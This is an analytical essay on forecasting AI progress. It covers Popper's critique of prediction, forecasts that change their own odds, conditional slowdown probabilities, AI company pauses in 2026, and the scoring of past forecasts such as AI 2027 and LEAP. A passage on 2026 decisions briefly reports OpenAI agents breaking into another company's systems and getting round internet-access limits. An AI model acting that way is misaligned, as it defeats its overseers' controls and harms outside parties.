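In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), aimed mainly at Marxism, the philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that nobody can predict the course of history. He argued that history depends heavily on what people know, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will know in the future.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Popper defended it by pointing out that anyone who could work out today what scientists will learn in 2040 would already know it. He thought this applied to calculating machines as much as to human scientists. In AI, someone who could explain exactly how a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will work would be well on the way to building one.

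The main objection to Popper's argument is that people can predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. In 1975 Gordon Moore couldn't have described how engineers would make the chips of 2005, but he had a good idea of how quickly the number of components would grow. METR can likewise extend its trend line without knowing which training method will come next. Popper's conclusion follows only if not knowing the details also makes the overall direction unpredictable, which is often not the case.

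Popper's argument therefore still allows conditional and probabilistic forecasts. He accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and a forecaster can give a discovery a 30% chance without knowing its content. He rejected unconditional prophecy, the claim that history will reach a certain point whatever people learn or decide on the way. Barnett and colleagues come close to such a prophecy when they argue that no government can hold off full automation for long.

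Some readers object that Marx never made such a claim and only described tendencies. Mises Wire mentions this objection and sets it aside. People who extend trends in AI could make the same defense, but a tendency alone isn't enough to predict the year advanced AI will arrive.

Popper's distinction between laws and trends is more useful for forecasting AI than his main argument. A law of nature holds wherever its conditions are met, while a trend describes what has been happening in one place and lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. He pointed out that a population could grow for thousands of years and then stop growing within a decade. The percentage growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s and has since more than halved. Popper thought people mistake trends for laws because they can't imagine the conditions changing.

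He also stressed that human history has happened only once. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he says that however carefully people watch one caterpillar, they can't foresee that it will become a butterfly, though they could if they had seen other caterpillars change. Farmer and Lafond had many cases to learn from when they compared the falling costs of 53 technologies. But nobody has seen another civilisation get close to superintelligence and decide whether to carry on.

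### When the forecast changes the odds

People also react to forecasts, so a published forecast can affect the events it forecasts. This is usually called *reflexivity*. Popper called it the Oedipus effect, after the king whose father abandoned him because of a prophecy and so helped it come true.

Take a forecaster who announces a probability *p* that AI will cause a disaster in the next five years. The higher her number, the more governments do to prevent it, so that after the announcement

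true probability = 0.6 − 0.5*p*

| She announces | The true chance becomes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% |

Her forecast is accurate only if she announces 40%. If she knows how governments will react, she can find this number by solving *p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*. If she makes the same kind of forecast every year, she can also find it by trial and error. She announces 60% and learns that the chance was 30%, then announces 30% and learns that it was 45%, then announces 45% and learns that it was 37.5%. Each error is half the size of the one before. If governments reacted so strongly that the true chance moved by more than her announcement did, her errors would grow instead.

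Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that a correct public prediction exists under quite general conditions. The economist Herbert Simon proved much the same for election polls that year. Their result can be shown for this example on a graph with the announced probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting true probability on the vertical axis. A forecast is correct where the curve meets the diagonal. The curve can't be below the diagonal at 0% or above it at 100%, so if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

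An abrupt change in how people respond to a forecast can make an accurate forecast impossible. For example, governments might do nothing until the announced probability reaches 50%, and then take measures that cut the true chance from 60% to 20%. The true chance is then 60% if the forecaster announces less than 50%, and 20% if she announces 50% or more. Any probability she announces will be wrong, even if she understands both the technology and the governments perfectly.

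Politics often works like this, because a parliament either passes a law or doesn't. But even when the reaction is smooth, the proof may not help much, because the right number may exist without anybody being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react and how far they will believe her. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a more general model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

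Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters who choose their announcements partly at random can be right on average, however abruptly people react to them. In the example with the threshold, the forecaster could announce 49% three times out of four and 50% the fourth time. The event would then happen in 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%, of cases, and her announcements would average just over 49%. Someone who treated 49% and 50% as the same forecast would find almost nothing wrong with her record. But the event happens 60% of the time when she says 49% and 20% of the time when she says 50%, so her numbers are useless for telling the cases apart. Perdomo shows more generally that a forecast can pass demanding tests of accuracy and still explain none of the variation in what happens. The averages also work out only over many similar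 events, and AGI will arrive at most once.

The accurate forecast may not be the best one to publish, either. In the first example, announcing 40% leaves a 40% chance of disaster, but announcing 100% cuts it to 10%. A forecaster who cares more about preventing the disaster than about being right has a reason to exaggerate. If readers find out, they will believe her less, and her next warning will have less effect.

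A forecast can also make itself come true. Suppose an AI project has a 70% chance of success if investors fund it and a 20% chance if they don't, and they fund it only when a respected forecaster gives it at least a 50% chance. She would be right whether she announced 70% or 20%, so her accuracy would be very weak evidence that she understood the technology.

Which of these happens depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera separates "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, so they tend to make a forecast of heavy traffic wrong. Depositors who rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to are trackers, and they can make a sound bank fail. An AI company that speeds up because it expects its rivals to speed up is also a tracker.

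### Readers who can act

Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look*. In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times, he took the dangers seriously but also wondered what would happen if America paused and China didn't. AI 2027 supports both worries, since it describes an AI that kills almost everyone and a Chinese rival only months behind. A forecaster who wanted to correct for her influence on Washington might therefore not know whether to raise or lower her estimate.

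Warnings may also have brought money into AI. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and been important in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. As described earlier, companies have more recently spent heavily on chips and data centres partly to keep METR's curve rising.

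The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, starts from those companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing such research. If this forecast led to a slowdown and the automation came later than expected, it would be strange to call the forecast a failure.

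### Ways of handling a decision

Forecasters can leave decisions out of their forecasts. People who extend a trend usually do this, often without saying so. Over three months it does little harm, because companies have already bought their chips and hired their staff. Over ten years, the outcome may depend more on decisions than on anything technical.

It is better to state the assumption, as Lifland and colleagues did when they forecast that a SAR was likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down by much. Survey questions often leave it out. But a government can't learn what a slowdown would achieve from one conditional forecast. It also needs a forecast that assumes the slowdown happens. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices would change the dates. They think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because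 a 20% chance of some event doesn't show whether anything officials do would change it.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to estimate the effects of one such decision. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already tested. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would learn from it about six months later, so the real gap might hardly change. Limiting American companies' computing power would reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates partly depend on further choices, such as whether the Chinese government responds by spending much more.

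A forecaster who wants a single overall number also has to say how likely the decision is. For illustration, suppose that an SAR in 2027 has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 15% chance with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. Then

overall chance = 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15% = 42% + 4.5% = 46.5%

| Chance of a slowdown | Overall chance of an SAR in 2027 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 55.5% |
| 30% | 46.5% |
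| 50% | 37.5% |
| 70% | 28.5% |

Two people who agree completely about the technology can disagree about whether an SAR in 2027 is more likely than not. The answer changes when the chance of a slowdown passes about 22%, and few people could say confidently whether their own estimate is above or below that.

The 60% could mean either the chance of an SAR if nobody were allowed to slow AI down or the chance a forecaster should give after learning that nobody did. These probabilities differ because governments and companies are more likely to step in when AI is moving fast.

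Suppose AI is equally likely to be moving fast or slowly. If it is moving fast, the chance of an SAR is 90% without a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown is 50%. If it is moving slowly, those figures are 30% and 10%. In both cases, a slowdown divides the chance of an SAR by four. The averages are the same as before: 60% for an SAR without a slowdown, 15% for an SAR with one, and 30% for a slowdown. But most slowdowns now happen when an SAR would otherwise have been very likely, so the overall chance of an SAR is 42% rather than 46.5%. If the year ends without a slowdown, AI was probably moving slowly, so the chance of an SAR in such a year is about 51% rather than 60%. A forecaster who publishes a conditional probability should say whether it is the chance of an SAR if slowdowns were prevented or the chance given that none happened.

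War games can show what people might decide. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as senior American officials dealing with a crisis caused by AI. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises while writing AI 2027, with players playing governments, AI companies and the AIs themselves. A player who has to answer a Chinese ultimatum in ten minutes may notice options and pressures that a forecaster at her desk would miss.

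Some evidence suggests that acting out a conflict helps people predict the decisions made in it. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested this in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), using disguised descriptions of six conflicts. People who only read about the situation predicted the decision correctly 28% of the time, game theorists 37%, and groups who played the parties 64%. The improvement counts against the idea that choices are simply unpredictable.

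It's less clear how well this carries over to AI. Green's participants chose between a few possible decisions in familiar kinds of dispute. In a game about superintelligence, the designers have to decide what the AI can do, and their decision may determine how the game ends. If players agree to a pause in 10 games out of 25, it doesn't follow that a real pause has a 40% chance, because the players aren't the leaders who would make the decision and the designers chose the starting scenario.

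Some exercises do not try to predict anyone's decisions. In July 2026 the nonprofit Partnership on AI brought 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations to Washington. *Planning for More Than One Future* (Partnership on AI, 2026) describes how the participants mapped two very different futures and worked backwards to identify steps worth taking that year in either case.

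### Recommending instead of predicting

The AI Futures Project went further with its proposal *AI 2040: Plan A*, also published in July 2026. In the proposal, the American and Chinese governments agree to a slowdown that each can verify. Companies in several countries develop AI slowly and share everything about it except the model weights. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, whereas it would have arrived in 2030 without the governments' intervention.

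The group that wrote AI 2027 didn't find a believable way to get more time in that scenario, so in their new one they sensibly started from the extra time and worked out what governments would have to do to get it. Scott Alexander argues for this approach in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He asks what people would have to do to be able to tell their children honestly that they had risen to the occasion, and thinks it is a problem if nobody can answer.

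Kokotajlo doesn't claim that the plan is likely. He told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that will probably ignore it. That is a fair defence of a recommendation, but it means that 2040 is not his forecast. The date in *AI 2040* that can be read as a forecast is 2030, which assumes that the two governments don't act.

A recommendation still relies on predictions about people. One reader who commented on the launch post admired the scenario but thought it left its political assumptions unstated. The main one seemed to be that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as the AI safety community does, as a race to superintelligence that is inseparable from competition with China. The reader also asked why the government doesn't take over the AI companies, which might appeal to voters more than any treaty. Another commenter, in the *AI 2040 Plan A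 thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that something so far from policymakers' usual concerns would persuade them.

These objections concern whether anyone will adopt the plan and what else a frightened government might do, so they don't show that the plan is bad. A plan that works only if two rival governments both follow it closely is much riskier than one that still helps when they follow half of it. People who propose a plan therefore need some idea of how likely governments are to follow it, even though they aren't forecasting.

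### What companies decided in 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI companies chose several times to hold back, so the period was a good test of whether forecasters had allowed for such choices.

| When | Decision | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run | The large run started on 28 August |
| September | OpenAI paused most work that let its most capable models use tools, including training | It meant to resume once it had better safeguards |
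| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | It had released a later version, Astra 6.2, by late November |
| September | Six technology companies and President Trump signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors | The accord is voluntary and courts can't enforce it |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next base model by at least six weeks | Smaller research projects continued |

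OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and later got round limits on their internet access. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the tasks it was allowed to do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace themselves.

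Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in a second essay on 30 November. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its goals match what people want. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work, and would extend the delay if security wasn't good enough by January. Hours after the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become.

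Few forecasters, if any, appear to have published a probability for any of these decisions beforehand. AI 2027 rated a race as more likely than a slowdown, but that judgement concerned a single vote in a story set in 2027. Mowshowitz's November estimate for an SAR in 2027 allowed for a slowdown, but he gave no separate probability for one on his blog, thezvi.

The omission is understandable, because until OpenAI's agents caused an incident, few people had a reason to ask whether the company would stop training for two weeks in August. This is close to Popper's point, since the decision depended on something nobody knew yet. But forecasters could have asked a broader question, such as whether any leading company would suspend a major training run for safety reasons before the end of 2026. They could have estimated that probability without foreseeing the incident, just as insurers estimate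 how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones.

The public forecasts that followed METR's report can't have caused Anthropic's decision to delay, though the company may have seen some of METR's evidence earlier. The report and forecasts came out in early November, and Amodei announced the delay at the end of the month. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the document it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. METR published its report ten days later.

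Tech Trenches is sceptical about the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or can check when training begins. Two of Anthropic's new models also came out on 9 November as usual. The article still accepts that something was probably postponed, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risks. Mother Jones similarly reports that outside groups such as METR get access to AI companies only if the companies allow it, and that rules for independent audits are still being developed.

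This makes it hard to score a forecast that assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a reasonable description of how much six weeks matters in a race. But it would delay an SAR by six weeks at most, and probably by less, since Anthropic kept up its smaller research projects. If the first SAR appears in February 2028, the AI Futures Project could say that the pauses violated the forecast's assumption, and a critic could answer that six weeks is too short to count. They could settle this beforehand by agreeing, for instance, that a slowdown is substantial if the leading company halts its largest training runs for a total of three months.

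The effect of a slowdown depends on its type as well as its length. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that goes beyond its earlier ones before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new model every four months and needed each one's help to start on the next, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to seven months, and a 14-day wait would stretch it to about four and a half. If the company could do most of the preparation with the previous model, even the longer wait would change little.

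Amodei supports such measures because he thinks that the danger from AI depends largely on its developers and the societies that regulate them, and that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that bad choices could make things much worse but doubts that careful management and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. They disagree about what would happen if companies behaved well, and a single percentage for the risk of catastrophe would hide this. Amodei could give a high number if he expected companies to behave badly, and Mowshowitz could give the same number whatever he expected of them.

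A forecaster looking ahead to 2027 has more evidence now than she would have had in June. Leading companies have paused some of their work several times within a few months, so she could reasonably think it more likely than not that at least one will do so again. These were mostly short pauses by single companies, which chose for themselves when to stop and restart. There is no comparable record for a binding law or a US-China agreement that halts the largest training runs for a year, and she should give that a separate and much lower probability.

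## How the forecasts have turned out

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but the target dates have passed for many forecasts of smaller developments, such as benchmark scores, company revenue and a gold medal at a maths olympiad. Single-outcome predictions are easier to score than other kinds, because the event either happens by the stated date or doesn't.

### Scoring different kinds of claim

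One common way to score a probability distribution is the *logarithmic score*, which depends only on *p*, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Written as a penalty, it is

penalty = −log₂ *p*

The penalty is 0 for a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of 100%, and 1 for a forecaster who gave it 50%. Each further halving of the probability adds 1, and a forecaster who gave the outcome 0% gets an infinite penalty.

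Suppose a milestone is sure to arrive in 2027, 2028, 2029 or 2030. Forecaster A puts 70% on 2027 and 10% on each of the other years, while forecaster B puts 25% on each year.

| The milestone arrives in | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.51 | 2 |
| Any other year | 3.32 | 2 |

A does better than B by 1.49 if the milestone arrives in 2027 and worse by 1.32 if it doesn't. If the true chance of 2027 is *q*, A does better on average when 1.49*q* is greater than 1.32(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 47%. A can therefore do better on average even if she is overconfident. For example, if the true chance is 55%, her 70% is too high, but it is closer to the true chance than B's 25%.

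The rule also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If A believes her own numbers, her expected penalty is 1.36. It would rise to 2.02 if she claimed 97% to sound bolder and left 1% for each of the other years.

Many tournaments use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. Under that rule, A would need a 47.5% chance of 2027, so the choice between the two rules hardly matters here. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) explains that the Forecasting Research Institute now converts Brier scores, because they are hard to read, to a scale on which 100% is perfect foresight and 50% is the result of always guessing even odds.

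One result is weak evidence about which forecaster is better. Someone who trusted A and B equally should favour A by only 74% to 26% if 2027 proves correct. She would need dozens of forecasts to check A's calibration, that is, whether things A calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Crowds are generally well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which the forecasts mostly matched how often events happened, though forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased.

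A tendency has no date or probability, but its rate can be scored. The score should cover only the time when the tendency's conditions held. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 would have given a forecast of about 3.3 hours a year later. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, which is 3.6 doublings instead of 1.7. The forecast would have been right about the direction, but the horizon grew at about twice the predicted rate.

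A long scenario is bound to be wrong somewhere, so a grader has to check each claim separately rather than mark the whole story true or false. The overall result will depend on how she weights the claims.

A set of scenarios can hardly turn out wrong. The OECD's four scenarios, for instance, cover every speed of progress, so any future will fit one of them. A set is not much use if it leaves out an event that wrecks a plan, but leaving an event out is not the same as predicting that it won't happen.

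### Older predictions

Early forecasts of AI have a bad reputation, partly because of a study that contained a mistake. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They concluded that experts' predictions contradicted one another considerably, and looked just like those of non-experts and like old predictions that had already failed.

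Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, noticed that their public dataset didn't divide people into experts and non-experts, and traced the finding to a spreadsheet error. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, agreed, and explained that a misunderstanding about what his data codes meant had led to the false conclusion. He pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

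Another weakness of the dataset is that it consists largely of predictions people chose to make in public. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found that people who make public statements name earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. Only six of the predictions were made before 1980, and those probably named earlier dates than the later ones did. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The common view that the pioneers were wildly overoptimistic may therefore be true mostly of the few who made bold claims in public.

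The reanalysis also found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how far away they thought AI was. This counts against the suspicion that forecasters predict AI will arrive just within their own lifetimes.

### A tournament from 2022

A tournament avoids some of these problems, because the organisers choose the questions and the participants before anyone knows the answers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists, who answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had known answers when it was written. On four of them, AI did much better than most participants had expected:

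| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

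The average logarithmic penalty for these figures is about 3.7 for the superforecasters and 2.2 for the experts. The experts clearly did better, but this is weaker evidence than four independent wins would be, because most of the misses probably have the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected.

Forecasts about climate technology, by contrast, were too optimistic. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, almost twice the superforecasters' figure, but the actual total was 0.01 million. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but it happened only in AI. The AI experts may have done well partly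 because people tend to expect a lot from their own field. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

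The direction of forecasters' errors has also depended on what they were forecasting. An earlier analysis for Open Philanthropy found that AI forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

### Eighteen months of AI progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and he himself had expected. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, the monthly expert panel, which he joined in August 2025.

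| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
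| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low, and these were his two clear misses. His other three formal forecasts were within his stated ranges, although his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

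Company leaders were the only group that mostly expected too much. Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that it would have been sensible to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18. But 18 months is three times as long as promised. If "powerful AI" takes one to three times as long as Anthropic forecast in March 2025, it would arrive between late 2026 and early 2031.

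Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also misread low scores. He reckons a model that goes from 2% to 4% on a benchmark has improved about as much as one that goes from 10% to 20%, so a test can look far too hard for models shortly before they master it.

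Some forecasts were about right. Todd and most of the others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the typical forecast for the end of 2025 was close on most benchmarks. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The clearest miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. On OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60%. Epoch called that fairly close based on a result of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%.

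Todd's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the median forecast for the end of 2025, though the two questions may have counted scores differently. His claim that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow therefore fits 2026 better than 2025.

### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project marked its own scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated a pace for each of 15 numerical predictions. Roughly speaking, if the scenario has a quantity rising from 10 to 20 over some period and it actually reaches 16, its pace is 60%. They concluded that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The same data support very different grades:

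| What goes into the grade | Share of AI 2027's pace |
|---|---|
| Average over categories of prediction | 58% to 66% |
| Average over all 15 predictions | 75% |
| Median of all 15 predictions | 84% |
| Time horizon, against the graph shown at publication | 66% |
| Time horizon, against a corrected version of that path | 104% |
| AI's effect on the speed of AI research | 17% |

Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on pace, so counting every prediction equally would have given Lifland and Kokotajlo a higher grade than averaging by category. They reasonably preferred to average by category because they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies own.

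The 17% is the easiest figure to misread, because the team has since revised the starting point it is measured from. The figure comes from their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI software research, which nobody can observe directly. After publishing the scenario, they decided that the speed-up in early 2025 had been smaller than they had thought. In an invented example, they first believe that AI made research 20% faster at the start of the year and predict 44% by the end, then later revise the actual figures to 2% and 24%. The speed-up has grown by only 4 points from the old starting point instead of the predicted 24, a pace of 17%, but it has grown by 22 points from the corrected one, a pace of 92%.

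The blog Second Thoughts (2026) first presented the 17% as the most important part of the grade, and its author corrected the post after Kokotajlo and Lifland explained the figure in the comments. Their explanation is correct but incomplete, because the old starting point was also part of the forecast. If AI helps researchers less than the authors believed, it is also further from automating research.

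Individual predictions missed in both directions. The scenario predicted that AI agents would improve from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best one reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation was several months behind the scenario's timeline.

The verbal predictions held up better, but some were easy to get right and others were hard to score. AI 2027 predicted agents that would impress people in demonstrations but bungle tasks in practice, which Lifland and Kokotajlo judge broadly accurate. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead, but they now estimate that the lead among American companies is two months at most. Finally, it predicted that AI would behave less outrageously in public than it had in 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked it. In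 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed, and Lifland and Kokotajlo couldn't say whether this contradicted the prediction.

The choice of grade affects when a reader would expect superintelligence. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, by a simple calculation, it would end about a year earlier, in the summer of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo's own adjusted range was later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly.

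According to Todd, the group's August 2026 update raised its estimate of the pace of events to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Revenue has been well above the scenario's figures. The scenario had the largest AI company earning revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was around $65 billion.

### A Millennium problem by 2040

Most of LEAP's forecasts can't be scored yet. For example, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert expects AI to use 7% of American electricity and assist in 18% of working hours by 2030.

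In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. People had solved one of them by 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports an expert panel's forecasts, made in August and September of that year, of when AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems. The median expert gave a 10% chance of this by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

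Many other forecasters were more doubtful. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 put such a result around 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in maths. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

In autumn 2026 mathematicians and AI companies claimed proofs for two of the problems. On 8 September OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) reports that around 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and had a solution after 88 hours. OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A computer check can't by itself establish that the statement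 in the code is the one mathematicians meant, and in September outside experts still had to examine the result. Todd wrote in October that full validation could take several years. In November the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich spoke of the Riemann hypothesis as solved, according to Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, has had more outside checking. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the 17-million-line Lean proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November. The next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used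 several independent checking programs. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic later cut the proof to 76,000 lines. But no human yet fully understands it, and the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

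Neither result counts yet for LEAP. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. This requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

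Because of the waiting period, a proof published in late 2026 can't qualify before late 2028, so the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no. A panellist who expected these proofs but forgot the waiting period and answered 50% will receive a penalty of 1, compared with 0.03 for Mayland. The answer for 2030 could also be no, since the institute took more than seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem people had already solved.

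The experts gave a 60% chance that this would happen by 2040. It now looks likely to, and if it does, their penalty will be a modest 0.74. They seem to have underestimated how soon AI would be able to do such mathematics, but many of those who gave low numbers mentioned the waiting period, so their 20% for 2030 understates what they expected AI to be able to do by then.

### From benchmarks to unprecedented events

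Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. This implies that AGI will also come sooner than most people expect, but only if the remaining steps are like the ones people have already measured. Naam's figures from inside AI companies suggest that success on real work may be growing more slowly than success on tests.

The problem is worse for AI 2027. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts described it as two stories, in which progress continues fairly normally until early 2027 and then AI suddenly takes over most office work. All the graded predictions come from the first story. The blog's author argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slow, complicated change make nearly the same predictions about the period before AI is very capable. Lifland replied that he expects evidence for one side or the other before then, though it will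 need careful interpretation. If he is right, the most useful tests are forecasts where the two camps disagree, such as how much AI speeds up AI research, which the AI Futures Project has had to guess.

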